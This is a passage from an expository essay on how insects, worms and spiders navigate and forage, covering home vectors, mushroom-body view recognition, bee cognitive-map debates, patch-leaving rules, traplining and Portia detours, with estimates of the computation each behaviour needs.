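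The memory is the least certain part of the model. Stone and colleagues measured the speed and compass signals, but inferred the accumulation from the circuit's wiring and from what the circuit would have to do. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* lists many rival models, which differ in whether the brain stores the home vector as separate components or as a whole. Stone and colleagues also suggest that the circuit originally steered animals towards a desired heading, and that path integration later evolved from this ability.

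### Going back to the food

To let a bee return to a good patch of flowers, Le Moël and colleagues add one memory neuron to their model for each place worth remembering. When the bee reaches the food, the strengths of the neuron's 16 synapses change to match the 16 memory cells, so the neuron stores the home vector at that spot. When the neuron is active later, it subtracts the stored vector from the current one.

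Suppose the food is 40 metres east and 30 metres north of the nest. The stored vector is then 40 metres west and 30 metres south. At the nest, the current home vector is zero, and zero minus the stored vector is 40 metres east and 30 metres north, so the ordinary homing circuit steers the bee to the food. If she finds no food there, she can switch to the memory of another patch, 20 metres west and 30 metres north of the nest. The subtraction then gives 60 metres due west, which is the direct route between the two patches, even if she has never flown it.

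The simulated bees also learned to visit several feeders in an efficient order. In one run with five feeders, the bee found two by wandering on its first trip and had memorized all five by the seventh. From the eighth trip onwards, it mostly took the shortest route, as repeated visits made the memories more precise. Nobody had identified such memory neurons when Le Moël and colleagues published, and they call the added circuitry hypothetical.

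There is now better evidence that bees store vectors in this way, though not for the neurons involved. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied bumblebees that foraged on foot. The bees transferred several vectors from path integration into long-term memory, kept them side by side and recalled them at a familiar place to head home.

### When the home vector is wrong

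Path integration tracks only the insect's own movements, so it misses any distance she is carried. In *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing*, the experimenters caught ants at a feeder 125 centimetres from the nest and put them down 50 centimetres to one side. The ants ran towards where the nest would have been if they had not been moved. They kept going that way for an average of 48 centimetres after a move to the left and 65 after a move to the right, then curved towards the real nest.

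The ants eventually correct themselves, but they need another source of information to do it. A home vector can also point straight through an obstacle. *The potential underlying mechanisms during learning flights* notes that the insect then has to rely on local guidance, such as following a wall or steering away from looming objects.

How much an insect relies on its home vector depends on where it lives. Pfeffer and Wolf describe an experiment in which Cornelia Bühlmann and colleagues gave two species of desert ant the same tasks, with or without landmarks. The North African species, which lives on featureless salt pans, relied more on path integration. The Australian species, which lives among grass tussocks and shrubs, relied more on landmarks. It is still unclear whether the ants inherit this difference or learn it.

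### How the mushroom body recognises a view

An ant can learn a route through clutter in a single journey and follow it later without a home vector. This requires a memory of what the route looks like, which is likely stored in the mushroom body. There, a modest number of inputs connect to a very large number of Kenyon cells, which then converge on a few outputs.

Ardin, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Using an Insect Mushroom Body Circuit to Encode Route Memory*, enlarged a model of how fruit flies learn smells and used images as its input. Each of its 360 input cells receives one pixel of a panorama 36 pixels wide and ten high. Each of its 20,000 Kenyon cells receives signals from ten randomly chosen input cells and fires only if several are active together. As a result, a view activates only about 200 Kenyon cells, and even fairly similar views activate different groups.

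All 20,000 Kenyon cells connect to a single output cell, and every connection starts out strong. When a reward signal arrives, the connections from the currently active Kenyon cells become weak and stay weak. If the ant sees the same view again, the same cells fire but can no longer excite the output cell, so a silent output cell indicates a familiar view. An unfamiliar view activates cells whose connections are still strong, and the output cell fires. In the model, path integration could supply the reward signal whenever the home vector gets shorter, so an ant running home would automatically store the views she sees while heading the right way.

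To follow the route later, the simulated ant scans 60 degrees to either side, picks the heading at which the output cell fires least, steps 10 centimetres that way and scans again. It doesn't need to work out where it is or which stored view it is matching.

Ardin and colleagues tested this in a virtual copy of scrubland where they had tracked 15 ants between a feeder and a nest 7.5 metres away. Grass tussocks blocked the ants' view of distant landmarks. Each ant's route was about eight metres long, and the team trained the network on 80 views from it, one every 10 centimetres, showing each view only once. Whenever the simulated ant strayed more than 20 centimetres from the route, they counted an error and put the ant back on the route. They compared the network with three other methods.

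| How the simulated ant chose its heading | Average errors per route |
|---|---|
| At random | 18.7 |
| Mushroom body model | 2.6 |
| Infomax, a network that adjusts every connection for every view | 1.5 |
| Perfect memory of all 80 pictures | 1.1 |

The mushroom body model came close to perfect memory, but the test was easier than navigating a real desert. No wind moved the grass, the light never changed, and the experimenters put the simulated ant back on its route when it got lost. In such cluttered surroundings, views match the ant's memories poorly more than 20 centimetres from the route, and the ant has little chance of finding it again.

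Later models are meant to make the method more robust. In *Opponent processes in visual memories*, the insect stores one set of views learned facing the goal and another learned facing away, and is drawn to the first and repelled by the second. The idea fits *Myrmecia* ants, which regularly alternate between facing the nest and facing the opposite way. *Investigating visual navigation using spiking neural network models* (Jesusanmi, Azevedo Amin and colleagues, 2024) cites support from behavioural experiments, modelling and brain lesions for the view that the mushroom body detects familiar scenes. Changes to the scene can still disrupt homing. Pfeffer and Wolf report that Australian bull ants homed much less well after builders felled trees and put up fences near their nest, but recovered quickly with experience.

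### How many views fit

The memory fills up because each new view weakens more connections, until by chance some unseen view sets off only weakened cells and looks familiar. If each view activates a fraction p of the Kenyon cells, a connection is still strong after m views with probability (1 − p)^m. With N Kenyon cells, the chance that a new view finds no strong connection at all is

P = [1 − p(1 − p)^m]^N

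Ardin and colleagues set the acceptable error, P, at 1% and solved for m:

m = ln[(1 − P^(1/N)) / p] / ln(1 − p)

With N = 20,000 and p = 1%, m is about 375. After that many views, only 2.3% of the connections are still strong, so the 200 cells active in a new view have 4.6 strong connections on average, and about one new view in a hundred has none. At one view every 10 centimetres, 375 views cover about 37 metres. Views could be spaced more widely on open ground, which would allow much longer routes.

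Doubling the Kenyon cells to 40,000 while keeping 1% active raises the capacity by only 69 views. Halving the active share to 0.5% with the original 20,000 cells raises it to about 610 views. Real route views resemble one another more than the formula assumes, but when the team trained the network on 1,200 of them, it still distinguished stored views from new ones on average, though with a good deal of noise.

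The stored memory consists of 20,000 connections, each either strong or weak, which would fit in 2.5 kilobytes. Storing 375 pictures at one byte per pixel would take 135 kilobytes. The network needs less memory because it only recognises pictures and can't reproduce them. *A Model of Ant Route Navigation Driven by Scene Familiarity* argues that this is a sensible way for an ant to save memory, since a network of a given size can recognise far more pictures than it can recall.

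The network's saving in computation is less clear. Ardin and colleagues say it needs much less than comparing each view with every stored picture. That is true in a brain, where all the Kenyon cells work at once. On an ordinary computer, passing one view through the network takes about 200,000 additions, while comparing it with 80 pictures of 360 pixels takes about 86,000 operations. The network needs fewer operations only when there are more than roughly 185 stored pictures.

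Either way, recognising a view takes far more computation than steering. One look takes forty times as much as a full second of path integration. *A decentralised neural model explaining optimal integration of navigational strategies in insects* joins path integration, route following and steering in one network. Of its roughly 4,200 cells, 4,000 are Kenyon cells, which it uses to recognise views. This is a small-scale example of the fourth step in the five-step argument, because knowing the surroundings takes most of the hardware and heading for the goal takes very little.

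### Whether bees have a map

Ants and bees clearly use home vectors and remembered views, but researchers disagree about whether bees also combine what they have learned into a map. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most investigators require a map to include at least several locations in a single coordinate system, so that the animal can work out a path between any two points. The paper also describes an intermediate case, a vector map, which holds several fixed points and the vectors between them but doesn't cover the whole space. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Robotics-Inspired Framework for Insect Navigation*, Lochner, Honerkamp and colleagues (2024) quote a common description of an animal without a map, which "knows where to go rather than where it is".

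The main evidence for a map comes from moving bees before they fly home. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes experiments in which researchers caught trained honeybees as they left a feeder, moved them in a dark box and tracked them by radar. Each bee first flew the distance and direction that would have taken her home from the feeder, as the displaced ants did. She then searched, and afterwards flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive, though neither was visible from where she set off.

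A bee could find her way home without a map if she had learned a home vector for each landmark and recalled it when she recognised the landmark. Such vectors would depend on the sun, so James Cheeseman, Randolf Menzel and colleagues tried in 2014 to upset the bees' sun compass. They anaesthetised trained bees for six hours, which slows or stops the internal clock that a bee uses to allow for the sun's movement. When released, the bees first flew off course to the east, as expected with a wrong clock. But *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* reports that they were then as good at getting home as bees with a correct clock. The skyline at the site had no feature taller than two degrees that could have guided them. Cheeseman's team concluded that the bees had used the pattern of the ground to locate themselves on a map.

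In a reply published the same year, *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, Allen Cheung and colleagues objected that the conclusion requires an odd kind of terrain, with enough visual information to tell a bee where she is but too little to guide her home directly. The clock experiment rules out home vectors tied to the sun, but a bee that steers by familiar views needs neither the sun nor a map.

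A straight shortcut is also weak evidence that an insect has a cognitive map. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built an artificial network with path integration and a bank of independent landmark memories to show that insect navigation doesn't require a map. The subtraction in Le Moël's model produces shortcuts as well. Radar tracking has shown bees taking shortcuts between feeders and the hive, but those flights have more than one possible explanation, although *Navigation outside of the box* credits the tracking with resolving the question.

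A honeybee that finds food performs a waggle dance in the hive, which signals the food's direction and distance. In 2023, Zhengwei Wang, Menzel and colleagues caught bees leaving the hive after following such a dance and released them elsewhere. These bees had never visited the food. They first flew roughly in the danced direction, but their searches were biased towards the food's true location. If the dance were only a flying instruction, they should have searched where that instruction led from the release point.

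This is harder to explain by familiar views alone, because the bees had no memory of flying to that food. A vector map would be enough, because a bee that recognised the release point could recall the vector from there to the hive and add the danced vector to it. Patel and colleagues found that bumblebees store several vectors and can recall one at a familiar place, as this would require.

To establish that bees have a full map, supporters would need to release them where no view resembles one they have learned, and show that they fly directly to whichever of several goals they currently want. The evidence would be stronger if bees that had learned of a change in one place, such as a blocked passage, immediately changed their routes from other places. Sceptics who say that views might be enough would need to show that a model without a map, given the views from a bee's height at the actual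 site and the bee's recorded earlier flights, reproduces both her successes and her mistakes.

Using a map would take little extra computation. Connecting every pair of ten places would take 45 separate routes, while a vector map needs only ten positions, and a shortcut takes two subtractions. *The Role of Landscapes and Landmarks in Bee Navigation* gives this kind of economy as a reason to connect places instead of learning each route. Even a detailed grid would need little computation. A circle one kilometre in radius holds about 31,000 squares ten metres across, and finding a way round obstacles by spreading out from the goal through every square takes about 250,000 comparisons, roughly the same amount of computation as one look through Ardin's network.

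Such a grid would be much harder to store and to link to what the bee sees. By Ardin's formula, if a honeybee used all of her roughly 340,000 Kenyon cells for this purpose and 200 of them responded to each view, she could hold about 6,400 views, too few for even one view per square. Ardin and colleagues expect that extra output cells, or connections with more than two strengths, would raise this limit. The formula also covers only recognizing a view she has seen before, whereas a map would have to supply where she saw it. A few dozen landmarks with a vector each would fit comfortably.

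## How foraging animals choose, leave and switch

A bee that can fly straight to a remembered patch of flowers still has to decide when to leave, where to go next, and whether to look for nectar at all if she is thirsty. The first two decisions each have a best possible answer, so we can check how close a small brain comes to it and how little computing that takes.

### When to leave a patch

Food often comes in patches that run down as an animal feeds. The ecologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem of 1976 gives the best moment to leave. The animal should go when its rate of intake in the patch drops to the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel time (Eliassen 2009). After that, another second in the patch brings in less food than an average second of foraging.

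Suppose that after t seconds in a patch a bee has collected

G × (1 − exp(−t/τ))

where G is all the food in the patch and τ sets how fast it runs down. If τ is 10 seconds, she has 63% of the food after 10 seconds and 86% after 20. If the flight between patches takes T seconds, her overall rate is the amount collected divided by t + T. This is highest when

exp(t/τ) = 1 + (t + T)/τ

With a 20-second flight to the next patch, the best stay is about 15 seconds, in which she takes 78% of the food. With a 60-second flight, it is about 22 seconds, and she takes 89%. She should therefore take more of the food in a patch when the next one takes longer to reach.

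Eliassen notes that the theorem assumes a forager with perfect knowledge of its habitat, and that such models often leave out how an animal could arrive at the best behaviour. One simple way is to keep a running average of intake, counting travel as zero, and to leave when current intake falls below it:

new average = old average + (current intake − old average) × (time step / memory)

If the average settles down, the forager is leaving when its current intake equals its average intake, which is the theorem's condition. With a memory of 200 seconds, the rule gives these stays:

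| Flight between patches | Best stay | Stay under the running-average rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 15.1 s | 14.7 s |
| 60 s | 22.2 s | 21.0 s |

In both cases the bee loses less than 0.2% of the best possible intake. Each update takes a subtraction, a multiplication, an addition and a comparison, so ten updates a second take 40 FLOP/s. The rule does so well partly because leaving at the wrong time reduces intake only slightly. A bee that kept its stays at 15 seconds after the flights had lengthened to 60 seconds would lose only about 4%.

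Food often comes in separate items, and a forager that compared its intake from moment to moment would leave at the first gap between them. Parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in other insects, seem to have a rule that avoids this. Madirolas, Al-Asmar and colleagues (2023), in *Caenorhabditis elegans foraging patterns follow a simple rule of thumb*, describe it as a single internal quantity that falls steadily with time and jumps up whenever the wasp finds a host. The wasp leaves when this quantity falls to a threshold.

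### What a worm with 302 neurons does

*C. elegans* eats bacteria, which grow in small lawns on agar plates in the laboratory. It rarely leaves good food. In *Sensory neurons couple arousal and foraging decisions in Caenorhabditis elegans*, worms spent about 97% of a 40-minute test on a lawn three millimetres across. Their heads touched its edge about once a minute, but they left only about once every 95 minutes. The review *C. elegans foraging as a model* reports that worms leave more often when food is scarcer or poorer, or when something impairs their feeding. They leave at random moments during bouts of roaming, and seldom while dwelling (moving slowly back and forth in one place). Serotonin promotes dwelling, and a small signalling protein called PDF promotes roaming.

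This is in the direction the theorem predicts. A full test would vary the distance between lawns and check whether the worms stayed longer by the predicted amount when the lawns were farther apart.

The theorem also covers patches that are not worth stopping at. In the example with 20-second flights, a patch holding less than about 22% of the usual food yields food at a below-average rate from the start, so a forager should pass it by. Haley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accept–reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study*, looked for this behavior by putting single worms in arenas with 19 tiny patches, in which the bacteria were about 20 times sparser than on the lawn the worms had come from. For the first ten minutes or so, the worms were on patches no more often than chance would predict. Later they settled on patches and fed. The worms had noticed the early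 patches, because they slowed at the edges of them just as they did at the edges of later ones.

A fading memory of better food would produce this pattern. If all the patches in the worked example suddenly held a tenth of their usual food, a forager using the running average would skip them for about 160 seconds, until its average had fallen far enough, and then start eating. Haley and colleagues fitted a richer model that includes the density of the present patch, the density of patches the worm has recently met and fed on, and how full the worm is.

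Rejecting poor food makes sense if better food is nearby. But the worms also explored first when the arena contained only one patch, so they kept leaving the only food there was. The rule could not represent that the rest of the arena was empty until the worm had spent time exploring it.

Madirolas and colleagues tested how much a worm takes into account when it chooses between patches of bacteria. They placed more than 20,000 worms on over 2,000 plates, each with five patches, and varied the bacterial density over four orders of magnitude and used twelve strains. The number of bacterial cells per square millimetre alone explained 80% of the variation in where the worms ended up. The dry weight of the bacteria explained much less.

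To test whether this served the worms well, the team confined single worms to patches for five hours and counted their eggs. The strains that attracted worms at low density were mostly the ones on which they began to lay more eggs at low density. Three of the eleven strains tested this way did not fit the pattern. One was the worms' usual laboratory food, which they may have learned to like. Counting cells may have misled the worms about how nourishing the other two were, although eggs laid in five hours are only a rough measure of reproductive success.

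Worms also learn from one another's chemical traces. In *Inversion of pheromone preference optimizes foraging in C. elegans*, Dal Bello, Pérez-Escudero and colleagues (2021) let groups of worms deplete a patch of food over about five hours. Some left early and some stayed to the end, which we would not expect if they all shared one threshold for leaving. The early leavers went towards the worms' pheromones and the late leavers avoided them. This makes sense in the team's model because pheromones at first mark other patches that still have food and later mark patches that worms have emptied.

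The change seems to come from learning. Worms were attracted to the pheromones after five hours with pheromones and food, but repelled after five hours with pheromones and no food. Worms that had gone hungry without added pheromones showed no clear preference, so hunger alone does not explain the avoidance.

A worm that has lost its food searches a small area intensively before ranging more widely. Calhoun, Chalasani and Sharpee (2014), in *Maximally informative foraging by Caenorhabditis elegans*, showed that a searcher would do the same if it always moved to gain the most information about the food's location. Calculating such a search exactly takes a lot of computation, but they found that a simple model that accumulates evidence up to a threshold comes close to it.

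### Which route to fly

A bumblebee has to visit many flowers to fill her crop, the stomach in which she carries nectar. Experienced bees often visit the same places in the same order, which biologists call traplining, after hunters who walk a circuit of traps. Finding the shortest circuit is the travelling salesman problem, and the number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of flowers, from 120 for five flowers to 3.6 million for ten and more than two billion billion for twenty.

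The best-known field test is by Lihoreau, Raine and colleagues (2012), in *Radar Tracking and Motion-Sensitive Cameras on Flowers*. They set five artificial flowers in a pentagon on mown pasture, 50 metres apart, too far for a bee to see one from another. Each flower held a fifth of what the bee could carry, and the team refilled it after every trip. Seven bees flew one at a time, for about seven hours each. Cameras recorded every visit, and radar followed five of the bees on some of their last trips.

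The bees needed about eight trips to find all five flowers. Each bee first flew the order it came to favour after about 18 trips, and by about 30 trips six of the seven were repeating theirs consistently. Every bee's favoured order was one of the two shortest, clockwise or anticlockwise round the pentagon. Meadows (2012), in *Understanding the Flight of the Bumblebee*, estimates that a bee tried about 20 of the 120 possible orders. If the bees had each tried 20 different orders at random, each would have had a 31% chance of including one of the two shortest, and all seven would have done so only about once in 4,000 experiments.

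Meadows also writes that the bees did not find the absolute shortest route, referring to the distance flown. The experienced bees had found the shortest order in which to visit the flowers, but their paths between flowers were not quite straight, so they flew 458 metres on average, while the shortest circuit measures 312 metres.

Lihoreau and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the bees' routes. None of the bees settled on the order in which she had discovered the flowers. Always flying to the nearest unvisited flower would also have produced the right circuit, but on about half of their five-flower trips the bees skipped the nearest one at least once. Shuffling the order at random and keeping any improvement would have taken around 100 trips, more than the bees needed.

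The team instead proposed a reinforcement rule, which Reynolds, Lihoreau and Chittka (2013) then tested on other experiments in *A Simple Iterative Model Accurately Captures Complex Trapline Formation by Bumblebees*. The simulated bee has a probability of flying from each place to each other place, which starts out higher for places that are close together. After a trip that visits all the flowers, she adds up the straight-line distances between her stops. If the total is no longer than her shortest so far, she multiplies the probability of each leg she flew by a fixed factor, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

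With a factor of 2, each reinforcement doubles the odds of flying that leg again. Four reinforcements raise a leg's chance from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80%. The bee soon flies mostly good circuits but still occasionally tries a different one. Simulated bees matched the real ones in how soon they found the best order, how soon they settled on it and how many different routes they tried.

The match is less impressive because the factor is adjustable. Reynolds and colleagues needed a value between about 1.5 and 4 to fit the field data, but about 1.1 to fit most of the data from a flight room where the flowers were a few metres apart. At 1.1, it takes 29 reinforcements instead of four to get from 20% to 80%. They interpret the factor as motivation, since a poor route adds little flying over a few metres. That is plausible, but they chose the value after seeing how the bees behaved.

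The model does better at predicting where bees will fail. Ohashi and colleagues had earlier tested bumblebees on three arrangements of ten flowers in a flight cage. The table compares how many bees established the shortest route with the simulation results.

| Where the nearest next flower lay | Real bees | Simulated bees |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 3 of 6 | About 80% |
| No link between distance and turning | 1 of 5 | 10% |
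| Off to one side, so that the bee had to turn | 0 of 5 | None |

The simulated bees never found the shortest route in the last arrangement because their initial preference for short hops led them away from it. With ten flowers scattered at random, after at most 65 trips, the average simulated route was less than 25% longer than the shortest. With twenty flowers the rule becomes impractical. Swapping two flowers in the visiting order would have shortened 98.5% of the best routes that the simulated bees found in a day.

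The pentagon was therefore an easy case, because always flying to the nearest unvisited feeder also produces the shortest circuit. Woodgate, Makinson and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Radar Tracking Illustrates the Development of Multi-destination Routes of Bumblebees*, again used five feeders with a shortest circuit of about 300 metres, but placed them so that this rule leads to a longer route. Only one of the six bees flew the shortest order, on 15 of her 47 trips. Two never visited all five feeders.

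The four bees with enough trips to compare shortened their trips over the first day from about 1,020 metres to about 540, mainly by exploring less and flying straighter. The order in which they visited the feeders did not make for a shorter route at the end of the day than at the beginning. According to *A model of resource partitioning between foraging bees based on learning*, these two field studies provided the most detailed data available on how traplines form. Together they cover 13 bees, and the more favourable result comes from the easier layout.

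The rule takes almost no computing. For five flowers the bee needs 30 probabilities and one remembered length, and an update takes about 70 operations. Even checking all 120 orders would take only about 600 additions, far fewer than recognising one view in Ardin's mushroom body model. So we could infer little about a bee's computing power from traplining between five flowers, even if she did it perfectly. The rule also leaves out telling the five places apart, which takes more computing.

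### When a flower disappears

After the radar tracking, Lihoreau and colleagues removed the furthest flower and put a new one 50 metres from two of the others. They followed three bees for eight more trips each. The bees kept flying their old circuit and stopping at the empty spot. Four flowers were not enough to fill a crop, so on a third of their trips they flew the whole circuit again, sometimes twice. They also made slow loops out into the surrounding field. One bee found the new flower on her first trip, and by her third trip she was flying the shortest circuit that included it. The other two searched in other directions and never found it.

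A bee with a map could have dropped the empty stop at once and flown directly between the stops on either side. Under the reinforcement rule, an old leg of the route weakens only when other legs gain, so the bee keeps going back. Going back is not necessarily a mistake, since real flowers refill. Eight trips may be too few to tell whether a bee is checking for nectar or repeating her old route.

Bumblebees take the size of a reward into account when choosing a route. Lihoreau, Chittka and colleagues (2011), in *Trade-off between travel distance and prioritization of high-reward sites in traplining bumblebees*, added one much richer flower to a circuit that bees had learned. The bees changed their route to visit it first when this made the trip 18% longer than the shortest route, but kept to short routes when it would have made the trip 42% longer. They had tasted the richer flower before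 making the change, so a rule that strengthens the legs of the route that lead to more sugar could also explain it.

### Which need to serve

Flies can learn that one odour means sugar and another means water. Whether they act on such a memory depends on what they currently need.

In *A neural circuit mechanism integrating motivational state with memory expression in Drosophila*, Krashes, DasGupta and colleagues (2009) trained flies to associate an odour with sugar. Hungry flies later chose the odour, while fed flies mostly did not. The team traced the difference to six neurons that release dopamine into the mushroom body. Blocking these neurons made fed flies go to the odour as if they were hungry, and activating them made hungry flies lose interest in it. The fed flies therefore still had the memory, but the six neurons kept it from affecting their behaviour.

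Thirst works through the same system. Senapati and colleagues (2019), in *A neural mechanism for deprivation state-specific expression of relevant memories in Drosophila*, found two neurons that become more active in both hungry and thirsty flies. These neurons release leucokinin, a signalling molecule that inhibits some dopamine neurons and activates others. Which memory guides the fly's behaviour depends on how this signal competes with separate signals for hunger. Waddell and Park suggest that such signals may also make hungry animals deliberate less and spend more time exploiting food they have found.

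In a simplified form, the fly's attraction to an odour is

(hunger × remembered sugar) + (thirst × remembered water)

Suppose one odour has a sugar memory of 0.8 and another a water memory of 0.6. A fly with hunger at 0.9 and thirst at 0.1 is drawn to the sugar odour with a strength of 0.72 and to the water odour with a strength of 0.06. If the needs are reversed, the strengths become 0.08 and 0.54. The fly changes its choice immediately, without new learning. The calculation takes two multiplications and an addition for each odour.

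### Rules, habits and strict goals

The fly's switch looks a lot like passing a devaluation test. After a meal makes sugar less valuable, the fly stops approaching the sugar odour without any retraining. Of these behaviours, this one comes closest to being goal-directed in the strict sense.

It still falls short, because the training delivered the sugar along with the odour, whatever the fly was doing. The fly learned what the odour predicts, but the experiment did not test whether it had learned the effects of its own actions. The formula can also adjust the value of a food only through its built-in needs. It would give the right answer when the fly is full, but it has no term for a particular sugar that has turned out to be harmful. Waddell and Park report that insects do change their behaviour after eating food that contains toxins. However, an insect that smells the odour while eating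 such food could learn to avoid the odour directly, without using the value of what the odour leads to.

Patch leaving and traplining are further from goal pursuit in the strict sense. The running average responds to what the animal has just eaten, and the trapline rule strengthens whatever has worked. Either rule could produce near-perfect foraging in an animal that does not predict what it will gain from its next move.

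Consistent choice also doesn't establish that an animal is pursuing a goal. The *C. elegans* review reports that worms learn their food preferences by eating the foods, and that these preferences are transitive, as Ross requires of an economic agent. A stored number for each kind of bacteria would be enough to produce such preferences.

A stricter test on bumblebees would begin with a trapline in which each flower has its own flavour of nectar. The experimenter would then give the bee one of those flavours in the nest, paired with something that makes her ill. On her next trip, a bee that knows which flavour each leg leads to should skip that flower before tasting it, while a bee following the reinforcement rule would fly there as usual and change her route only on later trips.

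## Planned detours and solutions to new problems

None of the foraging rules described so far requires an animal to work out where a move will lead before making it. The best candidates for this kind of planning are jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, from Africa, Asia and Australia. They prey mainly on other spiders, often by climbing into their webs. A *Portia* may be eaten if it approaches from the wrong side, and in the wild it sometimes makes a detour of more than a metre, losing sight of its prey on the way. Nobody has counted the neurons in a jumping spider's brain, but Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, give an estimate of only tens of thousands even for much larger spiders.

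### Two routes and one lure

Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) ran the first experiment on choosing between detours, reported in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*. A hungry *Portia fimbriata* started on top of a wooden cylinder 25 centimetres high, in the middle of a board one metre square. From there it could see two bent aluminium rods. Each began with an upright pole on the board and ran through several turns to a dish hanging from its far end. A dead spider hung over one of the dishes, and a magnet jiggled it until the *Portia* looked.

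To reach the lure, the spider had to climb down, walk to the foot of the correct rod and follow it to the end. The rim of the dish hid the lure from the board and the first part of the rod, so the spider had to choose a rod without seeing the lure. Each spider came from the laboratory and took the test only once, so none had learned the layout. Tarsitano and Jackson wiped the apparatus with acetone between tests in case a spider followed an earlier spider's scent.

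They used twelve arrangements. The correct pole lay roughly towards the lure in six and away from it in the other six. In four of the twelve, the spider had to walk past the wrong pole to reach the right one. A spider that always headed towards the lure would therefore have failed in at least half, and one that climbed the first pole it came to would have failed in four.

The twelve arrangements formed six pairs, each with the same rods but the lure over a different dish. In five pairs, the spiders touched the correct pole first significantly more often than the wrong one. In the sixth, very few set off when the lure was over one of the dishes.

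Many of the 624 spiders tested never touched either pole, so the results cover only those that did. Even of those that chose correctly, 35% gave up before reaching the dish. Nearly half of those that chose wrongly gave up at the top of the first pole, although the lure could not be seen from the top of either pole. Something about the wrong route must have put them off, but Tarsitano and Jackson could not say what.

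A later test gave much clearer results. In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders, several of them *Portia*. Each spider looked out from a tower at two boxes, one holding lures made from prey and the other pieces of leaf. The tower stood on a platform surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid, and a separate walkway led to each box. Once the spider had left the tower, the experimenters emptied both boxes. Cross and colleagues report that 251 spiders chose the correct walkway and 15 the wrong one, a success rate of 94%.

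The water mattered because, according to National Geographic (2016), other jumping spiders had ignored the walkways that *Portia* used in earlier experiments. With a different apparatus they could also choose a detour, so an animal's failure in such a test may only mean that it had no reason to try.

### Following the rod by eye

The simplest explanation for a detour is that the spider heads for something it can see. *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus* (Hill, 1979) reports that jumping spiders on plants pick a visible intermediate target, such as a stem, and move towards it before going on to the prey. Using a visible target reduces what the spider has to remember, because once it knows which pole to aim for, it can walk there and follow the rod. This explanation doesn't cover why *Portia* picks the right pole out of two.

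Tarsitano and Andrew (1999), in *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata*, proposed how the spider chooses a route. They gave spiders two routes to a lure, one of which sometimes had a gap, and recorded where the spiders looked before setting off. At first the spiders looked along both routes, but by the end they looked mostly at the complete one. Two rules accounted for much of this. A spider looking along a horizontal bar, away from the lure, kept turning in the same direction until its gaze reached the end of the bar, and then it turned back towards the lure. These rules keep the spider's gaze moving along a complete route but turn it back at a gap. The spiders then usually headed for the route they had looked at most.

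This rival explanation is better than Hill's because, if it were true, the spiders would choose correctly in all the arrangements where the rod is in plain view. Tarsitano and Jackson had earlier concluded that the spiders used no simple decision rules, because they found no pattern in which arrangements the spiders were willing to attempt. That is weak evidence about how a spider chooses once it has decided to make an attempt.

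In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, Cross and Jackson tested whether *Portia* detours only when it has to. They gave young *Portia africana* one winding walkway to the prey and, in half of the trials, a direct causeway as well. The table shows where the spiders went first after seeing prey from the tower. The numbers in brackets show how many spiders then completed the journey.

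| | Went straight ahead | Went to the winding walkway |
|---|---|---|
| Causeway present | 49 (41) | 11 (2) |
| Causeway absent | 22 | 38 (12) |

When the boxes held pieces of leaf instead of prey, none of 49 spiders went to the walkway. So the spiders responded both to the prey and to the missing causeway, in a single trial without training. But the rule "go straight if there is a path, otherwise go to the other path" would be enough to produce this pattern. Even without a causeway, more than a third of the spiders went straight ahead to the water's edge, and only 12 of the 38 that chose the walkway reached its end without turning back.

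Cross and Jackson reject explanations that rely on simple rules, as well as Japyassú and Laland's (2017) proposal in *Extended spider cognition*, which they read as doing without an internal representation. The simplest rule is not automatically the one to believe. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* recommends starting from what biologists already know about a species. Jumping spiders hunt varied and dangerous prey, and their brain regions for learning and memory are unusually large for arachnids, so some flexibility would be unsurprising.

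Following scanning rules may also be similar to planning. A program that finds which of two rods leads to the lure could start at the lure and work backwards, much as a spider's eyes do when they follow the rod. Each route has only six segments, so the search takes at most a dozen steps. Seeing the rods well enough to follow them takes more computation.

*Portia* spreads the computation needed for a detour over time. In the causeway experiment, a trial counted only if the spider had spent at least four minutes looking at the important parts of the scene. An animal with few neurons can use the same ones repeatedly, as long as the prey stays where it is. The spider also has to keep its choice in mind while it walks, which is a form of working memory. Earl (2023), in *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, argues that working memory is ancient and may not require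 a complex brain.

In all these experiments, the spider could see the whole problem before it moved. It had to remember its choice, but it didn't have to combine facts learned at different times. A clearer test of planning would show the spider the two halves of the route separately. From one tower, it would see which of two halfway platforms connects to the prey. From a second tower, with the prey hidden, it would see which path leads to which platform. A spider that only follows visible rods with its eyes would have to guess. The dispute over whether honeybees have a map depends on whether they have a similar ability to join separate memories.

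### A ball and a locked box

In 2017, an experiment by Olli Loukola and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London attracted much attention because bumblebees dragged balls to a target, which they don't do in nature. The bees first learned that a small ball in the centre of a platform meant sugar water. Later the ball was away from the centre, and they got sugar water only after moving it to the centre. *The Mechanisms of Insect Cognition* (Chittka, Giurfa and Riffell, 2019) lists the experiment as a case of tool use.

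Some bees watched a trained bee or a model bee move the ball, others watched a hidden magnet move it, and others had no demonstration. Those that watched a real or model bee learned the task most efficiently. In one version, three balls were placed at different distances, and the demonstrators always moved the furthest one because they had trained with the two nearer balls fixed in place. After three demonstrations, the observers were tested with all three balls loose. They moved the nearest one, even when it was a different colour from the balls they had seen moved.

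The observers had evidently learned more than a sequence of movements, but they may simply have learned how the platform looks when there is sugar. A bee that pulls a ball until the scene matches this memory is using feedback control, with the memory as her target. She doesn't need to compare the three balls, because a ball near the centre already looks closest to the remembered scene.

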